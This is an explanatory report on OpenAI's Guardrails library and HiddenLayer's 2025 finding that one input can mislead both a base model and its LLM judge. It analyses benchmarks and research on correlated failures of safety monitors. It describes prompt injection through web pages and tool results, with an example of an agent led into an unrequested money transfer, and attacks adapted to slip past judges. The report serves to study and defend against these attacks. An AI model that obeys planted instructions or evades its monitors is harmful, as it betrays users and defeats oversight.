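# LLM judges as safeguards: OpenAI Guardrails and the HiddenLayer finding of October 2025

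## What OpenAI released and what HiddenLayer reported

OpenAI Guardrails is an open-source software library that places checks around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on October 6, 2025, for developers who build products on such models. Some checks are plain filters, while others use a second language model to judge whether the text breaks a rule. On October 10, two researchers at the security company HiddenLayer published a criticism of this use of language models. The criticism matters beyond this one product because OpenAI had been teaching developers to build such checks since 2023.

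### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces its output one piece at a time. It continues the text it is given, for example by completing a sentence or answering a question. Most of the problems described below arise because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user wants summarised all reach the model as text. Here, "base model" means the model that does the user's task.

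A guardrail is a check that can block or alter a model's inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails need no language model, such as a filter that masks phone numbers in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a guide for developers, distinguishes input guardrails, which examine a request before the base model's answer can reach the user, from output guardrails, which examine the answer.

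An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess a piece of content and return a verdict or score. The guide gives an example for an imaginary assistant that may talk only about cats and dogs. The software sends the user's question to the base model and, at the same time, to a judge instructed to label it "allowed" or "not allowed". If the question is about dog breeds, the user sees the base model's answer, but if it is about horses, the user sees only a fixed refusal. The sample code uses the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, as both the base model and the judge.

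The guide then adds an output guardrail, in which a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for recommending particular breeds and the software blocks anything that scores 3 or more. OpenAI expected one of its example requests, from a new dog owner asking for advice, to pass both checks, but the answer scored 3 and the software blocked it. The example shows that a judge can also err when nobody is attacking it.

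A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. A customer who describes a horse as a very large dog to get riding advice from the cats-and-dogs assistant is attempting a harmless jailbreak.

Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It is direct when the user types the text. For example, a visitor to a translation website might enter a request for a poem, and the model writes the poem instead of translating the request. Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives through a web page, file or tool result. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe page without seeing that someone has planted a line in it asking for a joke, and the model ends the summary with a joke.

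Many language models can now do more than write. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with instructions and tools, which are outside functions the agent can use to act. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model writes a request for the weather function with "Tokyo" filled in, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the temperature to the model as text. Because the software receives the request before the function runs, a developer can add a check at that point.

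The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections is unclear in practice. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, which documents one of the library's checks, counts some prompt injections as jailbreak attempts. The 2023 guide used "prompt injection" more narrowly, for attempts to hide malicious code that a later function would run.

### The release of October 2025

OpenAI presented Guardrails at DevDay, its event for software developers, as part of a larger package called AgentKit. As OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes it, the package was meant to spare companies weeks of work in assembling agents from separate parts. Its centrepiece was Agent Builder, a visual canvas on which developers joined boxes into a workflow. AgentKit also had a registry for managing connections to company data and a kit for putting chat windows into websites. The launch page showed a customer service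 workflow with a jailbreak guardrail directly after the start and a hallucination guardrail just before the end. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.)

In Agent Builder, a guardrail was one of the boxes that made up a workflow. It returned a pass or a fail, and the developer chose what happened next. OpenAI's *Node reference* recommended responding to a failure by either ending the workflow or going back a step with a reminder about safe use.

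Developers could also use Guardrails without Agent Builder, through Python and JavaScript libraries. OpenAI released the Python code as a preview under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Developers replace the code that sends requests to a model with the Guardrails version, which runs the checks automatically. The checks also work with other companies' models if those models accept requests in OpenAI's format.

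OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes three stages at which a check can run. Preflight checks finish before the base model receives anything, so they suit tasks like masking personal data. Input checks, such as jailbreak detection, run alongside the base model to save time. Output checks examine what the base model has written. For agents, the library runs the prompt injection check before and after each tool call, and the other checks at the start and end of the conversation. When the library blocks a tool call, the agent can continue and explain the problem to the user, unless the developer has chosen to halt execution.

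By default, if one of the library's checks cannot run, for example because the developer has misspelt the judge's name, the software carries on as though the check had found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it protects only the service's availability. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

OpenAI lists eight built-in checks for the Python version of Guardrails, and the documentation describes a ninth, for prompt injection. Six of the nine use an LLM.

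| Check | What it looks for | Uses an LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Attempts to get round the base model's rules | Yes |
| Prompt injection detection | Tool calls and tool results that do not fit the user's request | Yes |
| Off-topic prompts | Conversation outside the business's subject | Yes |
| Hallucination detection | Claims that the developer's reference documents do not support | Yes |
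| NSFW text | Output unsuitable for a workplace | Yes |
| Custom prompt check | Whatever the developer's own instruction describes | Yes |
| Moderation | Content in categories such as hate and violence | No; it calls OpenAI's separate moderation service |
| URL filter | Web addresses that the developer has not allowed | No |
| Contains PII | Personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers | No |

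The two checks discussed in HiddenLayer's report have different purposes. The jailbreak check looks for signs of manipulation in the conversation. It is not meant to catch harmful requests made openly, which OpenAI leaves to moderation, so a developer who enables only the jailbreak check has no check designed for those requests.

The prompt injection check compares what an agent does with what the user wanted. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent requests both the weather function and a transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check blocks the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. The software also checks the data that the tool returns, and blocks a weather report that comes back with the user's bank balance attached. The default judge for both the jailbreak check and the prompt injection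 check is gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the examples in the documentation set the blocking threshold at 0.7.

The checks that don't use an LLM judge have different limits. A URL filter compares addresses with a list, so instructions elsewhere in the text can't change the result, but it checks only addresses. The personal data check relies on recognisable patterns, and SD Times' *Security lessons from AgentKit* pointed out that real data does not always follow them.

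### HiddenLayer's report and its reception

On October 10, 2025, Conor McCauley and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a single input could mislead both the base model and its LLM judge, and that this held for both the jailbreak and prompt injection detectors. They also called the approach "inherently flawed", but a test of one product is not enough to support that claim about a whole class of safeguards.

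In a guide dated December 19, 2023, OpenAI had warned developers that LLMs used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself", and that a single prompt injection might evade both the guardrail and the base model. It also warned that long conversations dilute a model's instructions and make jailbreaks easier, and that tightening guardrails to compensate leads to refusals of innocent requests. OpenAI advised developers to combine LLM guardrails with fixed rules or more traditional machine learning, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring real conversations. The 2025 library offers checks of both sorts, but it relies on an LLM judge to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections.

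HiddenLayer's report is less of a discovery, but easier to believe, because OpenAI had warned of the weakness in general terms almost two years earlier. McCauley and Schulz showed it in a product that developers could download that week.

HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it gains when a free alternative looks weak. HiddenLayer's *AI Guardrails for Safe and Compliant AI* advertises a product that combines safety guardrails with the blocking of prompt injections. The company also competes directly with OpenAI's free library, through a package of guardrails for the Agents SDK, OpenAI's code library for building agents. HiddenLayer released version 0.4.0 of that package on April 8, 2026, and it is available on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the sweeping part of the claim, but a much weaker reason to doubt that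 the test succeeded, since OpenAI itself had told developers to expect failures of this kind.

The press accepted the report without question. On October 13, Malwarebytes, another security company, published *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), which reported that researchers had broken the new toolkit almost immediately and quoted OpenAI's warning of 2023. The article also called protecting language models a difficult problem and said that nobody should mock the companies for trying. It cited a March 2025 comparison of three AI platforms by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, in which one platform blocked barely half of the jailbreak attempts and the others did better. It quoted no reply from OpenAI to HiddenLayer's report. SD Times, a magazine for software developers, found the design of Guardrails thoughtful but argued that each check relies on an assumption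 that does not always hold in real use.

### What became of Guardrails

On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder and its Evals platform for testing models. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that Agent Builder shut down on November 30, 2026. OpenAI directed developers to the Agents SDK if they wanted to keep their workflows as code, and to ChatGPT Workspace Agents if they preferred to describe an agent in ordinary language. It advised those moving to code to review the safeguards at each step. The kit for chat windows remained available.

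The Guardrails library did not close with Agent Builder. In August 2026, it was not on *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products and models due for retirement. That is modest evidence, since the list mainly covers models and services that OpenAI runs itself. But OpenAI was still directing readers to the library's documentation in July, and in August OpenAI's *Agentic governance cookbook* still showed developers how to measure their guardrails with the library's evaluation tool.

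Development seems to have slowed soon after the launch. The Python library reached version 0.2.1 in December 2025, and that was still the latest release in April 2026, according to AppSec Santa's *OpenAI Guardrails*, an entry in a directory of security tools. OpenAI was still labelling that version a preview in March. The JavaScript library was also at version 0.2.1 in June, according to Pkg Stats' *@openai/guardrails*, a page that tracks published packages.

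OpenAI did not change the default judge in the months after HiddenLayer's report. In March 2026 its documentation for the jailbreak check still named gpt-4.1-mini and suggested a starting threshold of 0.7. By August OpenAI had scheduled the original gpt-5, the base model in the library's examples, to shut down on December 11, 2026, but had not scheduled gpt-4.1-mini for retirement.

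## How the OpenAI judge reaches a verdict

In both the jailbreak check and the prompt injection check, the library sends text to the judge, which writes a short verdict that includes a number. Ordinary code then compares the number with a limit the developer sets. The checks differ in what the judge receives and what OpenAI instructs it to look for.

### One request through the jailbreak detector

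When a customer sends a message to the cats-and-dogs assistant, the software passes it to the base model and the judge at the same time. The judge also receives earlier parts of the conversation, up to ten turns by default, because some users work towards a forbidden request through steps that each look innocent. A developer can reduce the limit to a single turn, but the judge then receives less text and can't detect a request that builds up over several turns.

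The signs of manipulation that OpenAI lists are attempts to override the base model's instructions, disguised wording, role-play, emotional pressure and gradual escalation. OpenAI gives the example of a plain request for bomb-making instructions, which shows none of these signs, so the judge should leave it to the moderation check.

The judge returns a true-or-false flag and the confidence score. In OpenAI's sample output, the flag is true and the score is 0.85, above the threshold of 0.7, so the software treats the request as a violation. If the score had been 0.6, the software would have allowed the same request.

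Developers can also make the judge write out a reason, but this is off by default. OpenAI found that leaving the reason out cut the median delay by 40% on average, without making detection worse. But without the reason, a developer who later investigates why a customer was wrongly blocked has only a flag and a number to go on.

When the score reaches the threshold, the library raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, this blocks the request unless the developer has chosen to handle violations another way. The customer never sees the base model's answer, even if the model has already finished it. OpenAI also advises developers to add a message to the stored conversation only after it passes the checks, because a blocked message would otherwise be sent back to the model with every later turn.

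### Two checks around a tool call

To check for prompt injection, the library sends the judge the user's goal, the requested tool calls and the recent conversation before any function runs. In the Tokyo example, a request for the weather alone goes ahead, with a score of 0.1 in OpenAI's sample output, but the check blocks the unrelated money transfer.

The library checks again after a tool returns data and before the base model receives it, because a harmless call can still return private information or a planted instruction. The judge should not flag refusals, incomplete answers, or actions that are merely clumsy. For example, an agent that looks up the same forecast twice is wasteful but still doing what the user wanted.

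The judge's comparison is harder when the user's task and the attack use the same kind of tool than when one calls for a forecast and the other for a bank transfer. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace, bank, travel agency and Slack chat in which researchers can test agents against planted instructions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while one of the attacker's goals is to have money sent to the attacker's account. Both require a transfer, so a judge has to compare the recipient and the amount with the user's request, as well as the kind of tool.

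The tool checks also add more delay than the jailbreak check. The jailbreak judge runs alongside the base model, so the user waits for it only if it is the slower of the two. A tool call has to wait for its check, and the base model then has to wait for the check on the result. With the default judge, each check takes a median of about 1.5 seconds. The longest AgentDojo tasks need 18 calls, which would mean 36 checks and about 53 seconds of waiting if the agent made the calls one at a time.

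### What the confidence score measures

The judge generates its score the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that 85% of the requests scored 0.85 are attacks. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two of the models it tested as judges, mostly gave confidence levels of 90% to 100% but were right much less often than that.

The scores are also coarse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 kept returning to a few round values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) counted how many different confidence levels each of nine models used on three sets of two-way classification questions. GPT-4.1-mini, the default judge in Guardrails, was right about nine times in ten, and its scores ranked the cases well, but it used only six levels on each set,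 across roughly 300 test questions. These were reading and medical questions, not attacks, so the exact number may not carry over to Guardrails.

Coarse scores limit what a developer can achieve by moving the threshold. If no request scores between 0.7 and 0.8, moving the threshold within that range changes nothing, but a small move past a common score can change many verdicts. OpenAI suggests raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 if the detector blocks too many harmless requests, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It also says smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier.

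OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates a program that adjusts the thresholds automatically. The demonstration used 16 conversations, eight of them jailbreak attempts, and deliberately started with a threshold of 0.95. The detector caught six of the eight attempts at that threshold, and at 0.90 it caught all eight with no false alarms. Eight attacks are too few to establish much, since a detector that catches only 70% of attacks would catch all eight about 6% of the time.

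The same demonstration shows how automatic tuning can go wrong. The program also lowered the off-topic check's threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 over four rounds because it kept measuring a recall of zero. Recall was probably zero because the sample conversations were labeled only for jailbreaks, which left the check no off-topic examples to find.

Sun and colleagues got finer scores, with up to 282 levels, by asking a model ten questions about each input and combining the answers. That takes ten times as many model calls, and it sometimes made a strong model's ranking worse. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) kept coarse scores in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. Their judge labels a message as safe or an attack, with high, medium or low confidence, and the software converts the answer into one of six scores.

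### The jailbreak benchmark

OpenAI tested four models as jailbreak judges on 4,000 conversations, half of which were attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks.

| Judge | ROC AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at 90% recall | Median delay | 95th percentile delay |
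|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate, and ROC AUC is the area under the curve. ROC AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

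The default judge's ROC AUC is 0.928, which is fairly good. But ROC AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would block a large share of a company's customers. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is more relevant to a business, and the default judge's recall at that rate is zero.

OpenAI's figures show that gpt-4.1-mini could catch at least 90% of attacks with a precision of 0.968, which works out to about 60 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless conversations, or 3%. It could not catch a useful share of attacks while keeping false alarms to 1%.

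The coarse score probably explains this. If more than 20 of the harmless conversations got the highest score the judge ever gave, any threshold low enough to flag an attack would also flag those conversations and push the false positive rate above 1%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 could then have brought the rate down to 1% only by missing every attack. This is an inference, because OpenAI's table does not give the individual scores.

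At 95% recall, the default judge's precision fell to 0.500, which is what a detector would get by flagging every conversation in a set that is half attacks.

The larger gpt-4.1 did almost perfectly and took about twice as long. However, slower models were not always more accurate. The median delay for gpt-5 was almost five times the default judge's, but its results were slightly worse than gpt-4.1's. gpt-5-mini was also slow and had the lowest ROC AUC of the four. On these figures, gpt-4.1 is the best choice for a developer who can accept another 1.5 seconds of delay. In some products users would not notice the difference, because a judge that takes three seconds adds no delay when the base model takes four to answer.

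gpt-4.1 may not do as well on other conversations. OpenAI drew the 4,000 conversations from a larger pool, and three quarters of the attacks in that pool came from one public collection, Red Queen. A judge that handles that collection well will get a high score even if it is weaker against other attacks. OpenAI also used gpt-4.1 to write the harmless conversations, by expanding single prompts into dialogues of five turns. That may have made them easier for the same model to recognise as harmless.

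### Two benchmarks for prompt injection

OpenAI has published two sets of results for the prompt injection detector that appear to contradict each other. The earlier benchmark used 1,000 synthetic traces, which are records of an agent's conversations and tool calls. Half contained a violation, such as an agent that was asked to schedule a meeting and also looked up the user's bank accounts. OpenAI reported that the default judge caught 98.6% of the violations at a 1% false positive rate.

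OpenAI later moved the documentation to a new site and replaced the first benchmark with a set of 1,046 AgentDojo traces and 537 synthetic violations. On this set, OpenAI reports a recall of zero for the default judge at the same false positive rate.

| Judge | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, earlier set | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, later set | ROC AUC, later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.986 | 0.0000 | 0.9865 |
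| gpt-4.1 | 0.998 | 0.0000 | 0.9794 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.998 | 0.0000 | 0.9536 |
| gpt-5 | 0.998 | 0.5845 | 0.9931 |

Most of this large drop could come from the small number of harmless samples. The later set has 1,486 violations and only 97 harmless traces. The harmless traces probably came from AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks that researchers can run without an attack. AgentDojo also pairs these tasks with attackers' goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 such pairs, which is consistent with the 949 AgentDojo violations in OpenAI's set.

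One false alarm in 97 is a false positive rate of 1.03%, which is over the limit. On this set, "recall at a 1% false positive rate" therefore means recall with no false alarms. The earlier set had 500 harmless traces, so a judge could make five false alarms and stay within the limit.

A single odd trace can therefore determine the result. The precision figures imply that the default judge could catch at least 95% of the violations with about two false alarms. For gpt-5, allowing about one false alarm raises recall from 58% to at least 95%. Even a judge with an actual false positive rate of 1% would have about a 62% chance of raising at least one false alarm on 97 harmless traces. The zero is calculated correctly but is poor evidence that the detector fails in use.

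The small sample doesn't show that the detector is safe, either. A judge with a false positive rate of 3% would raise no false alarms on 97 harmless traces about one time in twenty. It takes about 300 harmless samples with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. The high precision figures on the later set are also less impressive than they look, because a detector that flagged every trace in that set would have a precision of 94%.

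The earlier benchmark had enough harmless traces for a rough estimate, but OpenAI made all of them itself, and several models came close to a perfect score. The later one has more varied tasks but too few harmless traces. A useful test would combine AgentDojo's variety with several hundred harmless traces, preferably from real agents.

OpenAI describes no inputs aimed at the judge itself in its two prompt injection benchmarks or its jailbreak benchmark, so the benchmark figures neither confirm nor contradict HiddenLayer's finding. The AgentDojo traces use one standard attack, a message addressed to the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack, and that a proper test needs attacks adapted to the defence. They also measured success with ordinary code instead of an LLM, because text that hijacks an agent might hijack the evaluating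 model too.

### What false alarms mean in real traffic

Attacks make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of the requests most real products receive. Suppose a company's chatbot gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the 1,094 alerts are real attacks.

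The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set that was half attacks, because precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the input. OpenAI advises developers to use roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples in their tests. That is a reasonable way to measure recall, but it will greatly overstate precision for a product that is rarely attacked.

The default jailbreak judge would do worse than the detector in this example. At 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 2,997 false alarms, so about 3% of its alerts would be real. To make half of the alerts real at 95% recall, a company would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. None of OpenAI's benchmarks has enough harmless samples to measure a rate that low precisely.

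Harmless requests from real users can also be harder to judge than those in a benchmark. Le and colleagues, who work for the Singapore government's technology agency, took 770 harmless messages from public service chatbots, including legitimate commands that resemble attacks, and added 159 attacks generated by software. A small Google model, used as the judge with the researchers' own instructions, caught 87% of the attacks at a precision of 82%, which means about 30 false alarms, or 4% of the harmless messages. The agency nevertheless uses this judge in its live guardrail service.

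The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. If an alert only sends a conversation to a human reviewer, 999 false alarms are a nuisance. Guardrails blocks by default, so in the example 999 harmless requests would go unanswered. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* describes software that lets developers compare judges on their own labelled conversations. One mode replays a conversation turn by turn. A company would learn more about its false positive rate by testing a judge on a few thousand of its own labelled harmless requests than from any of OpenAI's published figures.

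## Why a judge can fail together with the model it protects

OpenAI's benchmark figures show how often a judge misses attacks in general. A missed attack does little harm if the base model resists it, so a developer needs to know how often the judge misses attacks that succeed against the model.

### One stream of text

An LLM judge has to read the text it assesses, which may come from an attacker. When a customer asks the cats-and-dogs assistant about horses, the developer sees the rule and the text to check as separate, but the judge receives both as a single sequence of text and continues it with a verdict.

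*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's score as something the model generates from the content and the instructions joined together. Companies train models to give some instructions priority over text from elsewhere, but this is a learned tendency that the software does not enforce.

A message can also affect the judge's confidence score, because the judge generates the score after reading the message. The message can't change the threshold, which is set in ordinary code. The base model reads the same message, so one piece of text could mislead both models.

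### HiddenLayer's argument

McCauley and Schulz start from the premise that if the base model is vulnerable to prompt injection, the judge must be too. It is plausible that both could be vulnerable, since both are language models that read untrusted text. But it doesn't follow that they will fail on the same input, which would require a single text that makes the base model do what it shouldn't and also makes the judge give a low score.

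The judge has a different task and instructions from the base model, and sometimes different training. In the example of the recipe page with a planted line asking for a joke, the base model fails if it adds a joke to its summary. A judge reading the same page has instructions to look for planted lines, so the line that misleads the base model is also the evidence the judge needs.

In both of HiddenLayer's demonstrations, the judge flagged the first version of the attack with 95% confidence. The judge failed only after the researchers adapted the attack to it.

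*Same Model, Different Hat* also merges two claims. One is that any LLM judge can be misled by some input. The other is that a judge is easier to mislead along with the base model when both are the same model or the same kind of model. The title suggests that sharing a model is the problem, but the conclusion is that developers shouldn't rely on LLM judges in general. For a developer choosing a judge, using one from another company would solve much of the problem if sharing a model is the main cause, but would help much less if all language models share the weakness.

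### The chance that both fail

The probability that an attack gets past both safeguards is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(judge fails | model fails)

How often an attack gets past both the base model and the judge depends on the share of attacks the judge misses among those that beat the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model and the judge each fail on 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the judge misses 10% of the attacks that beat the model, so both fail on 1% of all attacks. If the judge instead misses 60% of the attacks that beat the model, both fail on 6% of all attacks.

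The independent judge and the correlated judge both have an overall recall of 90%. Out of 100 attacks, the correlated judge misses six of the ten that beat the model and four of the other 90. OpenAI's published benchmarks measure only the judge, so they can't distinguish the two.

The difference grows when an attacker keeps trying. Over 20 unrelated attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if both safeguards fail on 1% of attacks, and 71% if both fail on 6%.

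Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the missing term for harmful requests. Karne sent each of 647 requests eight times to the base model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. When the requests were stated plainly, Gemma answered 71 of them at least once and refused the other 576 every time. Karne then counted how many requests each of four guard models flagged in each group, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages. The last two columns of the table below follow from those figures.

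| Guard | Share of refused requests flagged | Share of answered requests flagged | Both fail, measured | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 6.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Each of the four guards failed together with Gemma two to three times as often as expected by chance, although none of them came from Google. Karne attributes this to the model and the guards relying on the same cues to decide whether a request is harmful.

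Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity instead of the text. They flagged 28% to 68% of the answered requests, compared with 78% to 97% of the refused ones. Of the 21 possible pairs among all seven monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Nobody was trying to mislead the guards in this test, so it shows correlated failure can arise without an attacker. It does not show how often the Guardrails judge, which looks for manipulation rather than harm, would fail together with its model. The 71 answered requests are also a small group, and all the requests were single messages in English.

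### Whether models make the same mistakes

If language models tend to make the same mistakes, a judge from another company is less independent than it looks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

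Models agreed more when they shared a company or an architecture, but most of the agreement occurred without either. On the larger leaderboard, typical models from different companies and with different architectures agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had little else in common. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

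The formula's missing term is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so their figures don't supply that term.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how similarity between models affects judging. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% instead, the simplest form of the measure gives a score of 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

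Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

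In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This was only a correlation, and the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions. Marking exam answers also differs from detecting attacks. But an output guardrail's job is similar to marking, and a judge that shares the base model's false beliefs will pass statements that follow from them.

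Research on panels of judges comes closer to the missing term, because it measures whether judges are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

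Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

A panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

*SynthAVE* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models from the same family are more likely to fail together. It used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping products. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 when they came from the same family and 0.34 when they came from different families.

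These correlations can be applied to the invented example. If two safeguards each fail at a rate p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.53 gives 5.8%, and 0.34 gives 4.1%. Moving the judge to another family would prevent about 30% of the joint failures, but they would still be four times as common as if the safeguards failed independently. Because the correlations come from product labels rather than attacks, the example shows only how to calculate the size of such an effect.

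Other evidence suggests that model family matters less consistently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style and training seed (the random starting point of training) did not simply explain their shared errors, though one dataset showed a clear family effect. Together, these studies support choosing a judge from another family, but not treating that judge as independent.

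### How easily judges can be misled

There is more direct evidence for the broader claim that LLM judges in general can be misled. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of LLM judges, reviewed 45 closely, and found significant vulnerabilities. Such a survey can show that the problem extends well beyond one product, but not how often a typical judge fails, partly because researchers have more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones.

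Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared 15 attack methods, eight defences and 13 models in a common set of tests. They mostly studied judges that grade the quality of work such as translations and computer code. No family of judges was robust in all the tests, and no defence was best at all three of stopping attacks, preserving normal judgments and keeping costs down.

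Attacks succeeded about 76% of the time on average, both against models trained specifically to judge and against general-purpose models. The rate against GPT-5 was higher, at 83%. An attack counted as a success if it raised the score at all beyond what the quality of the work justified, so these rates make the problem look worse than it is. For GPT-5, the average unjustified increase was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of that size changes a verdict only when the score is already close to the threshold.

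How often the judge failed depended heavily on its instructions. In one test, a judge had to choose the better of two translations while an attacker promoted the worse one. The researchers kept the attack the same and changed only the prompt template, the standard wording that tells the judge what to do. A small Llama model failed 0% of the time with one widely used template, 7% with another and 73% with a third. With the first template, a small Mistral model failed 96% of the time, its worst result of the three.

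If the same model can fail on almost none or almost three quarters of the same attacks depending on its instructions, then a judge doesn't simply inherit its base model's weaknesses, and a developer can't tell how often it will fail just from knowing which model it uses. A test of one judge with one set of instructions is also weak evidence about other judges, including ones built on the same model.

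Separate training does not guarantee robustness either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) used 1,445 prompts to test ten models trained specifically as guards. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since Young designed them to probe for weaknesses. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's is not inevitable.

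Attacks can also carry over from one judge to another. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks developed against one open model worked on others in up to 62.6% of cases, so at least a third failed. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a single small Gemma model and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Some of that improvement may have come from adding stronger models rather than from diversity.

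### When the same model is a good filter

The strongest evidence against HiddenLayer's premise comes from Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*. Their system asks an ordinary LLM whether the data returned by a tool contains a planted instruction. If the LLM finds one, the software removes it and lets the agent continue. They tested the system on 629 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the filter.

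The filter reduced the attackers' success rate from 54.53% of the scenarios to zero. It missed 0.13% of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean data. The filter and the base model never failed together, even though they were the same model. A model's vulnerability to an attack therefore does not imply that it will fail to detect that attack as a judge.

The result depended on the filter's ability and instructions. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed 60% of the contaminated data when the prompt did not explain what prompt injection was. Adding a definition reduced this to 16% but raised false alarms from almost none to 11%. Among three Qwen models, the largest came close to GPT-4.1 and the smallest was unusable. Shi and colleagues did not test gpt-4.1-mini, the default judge in Guardrails.

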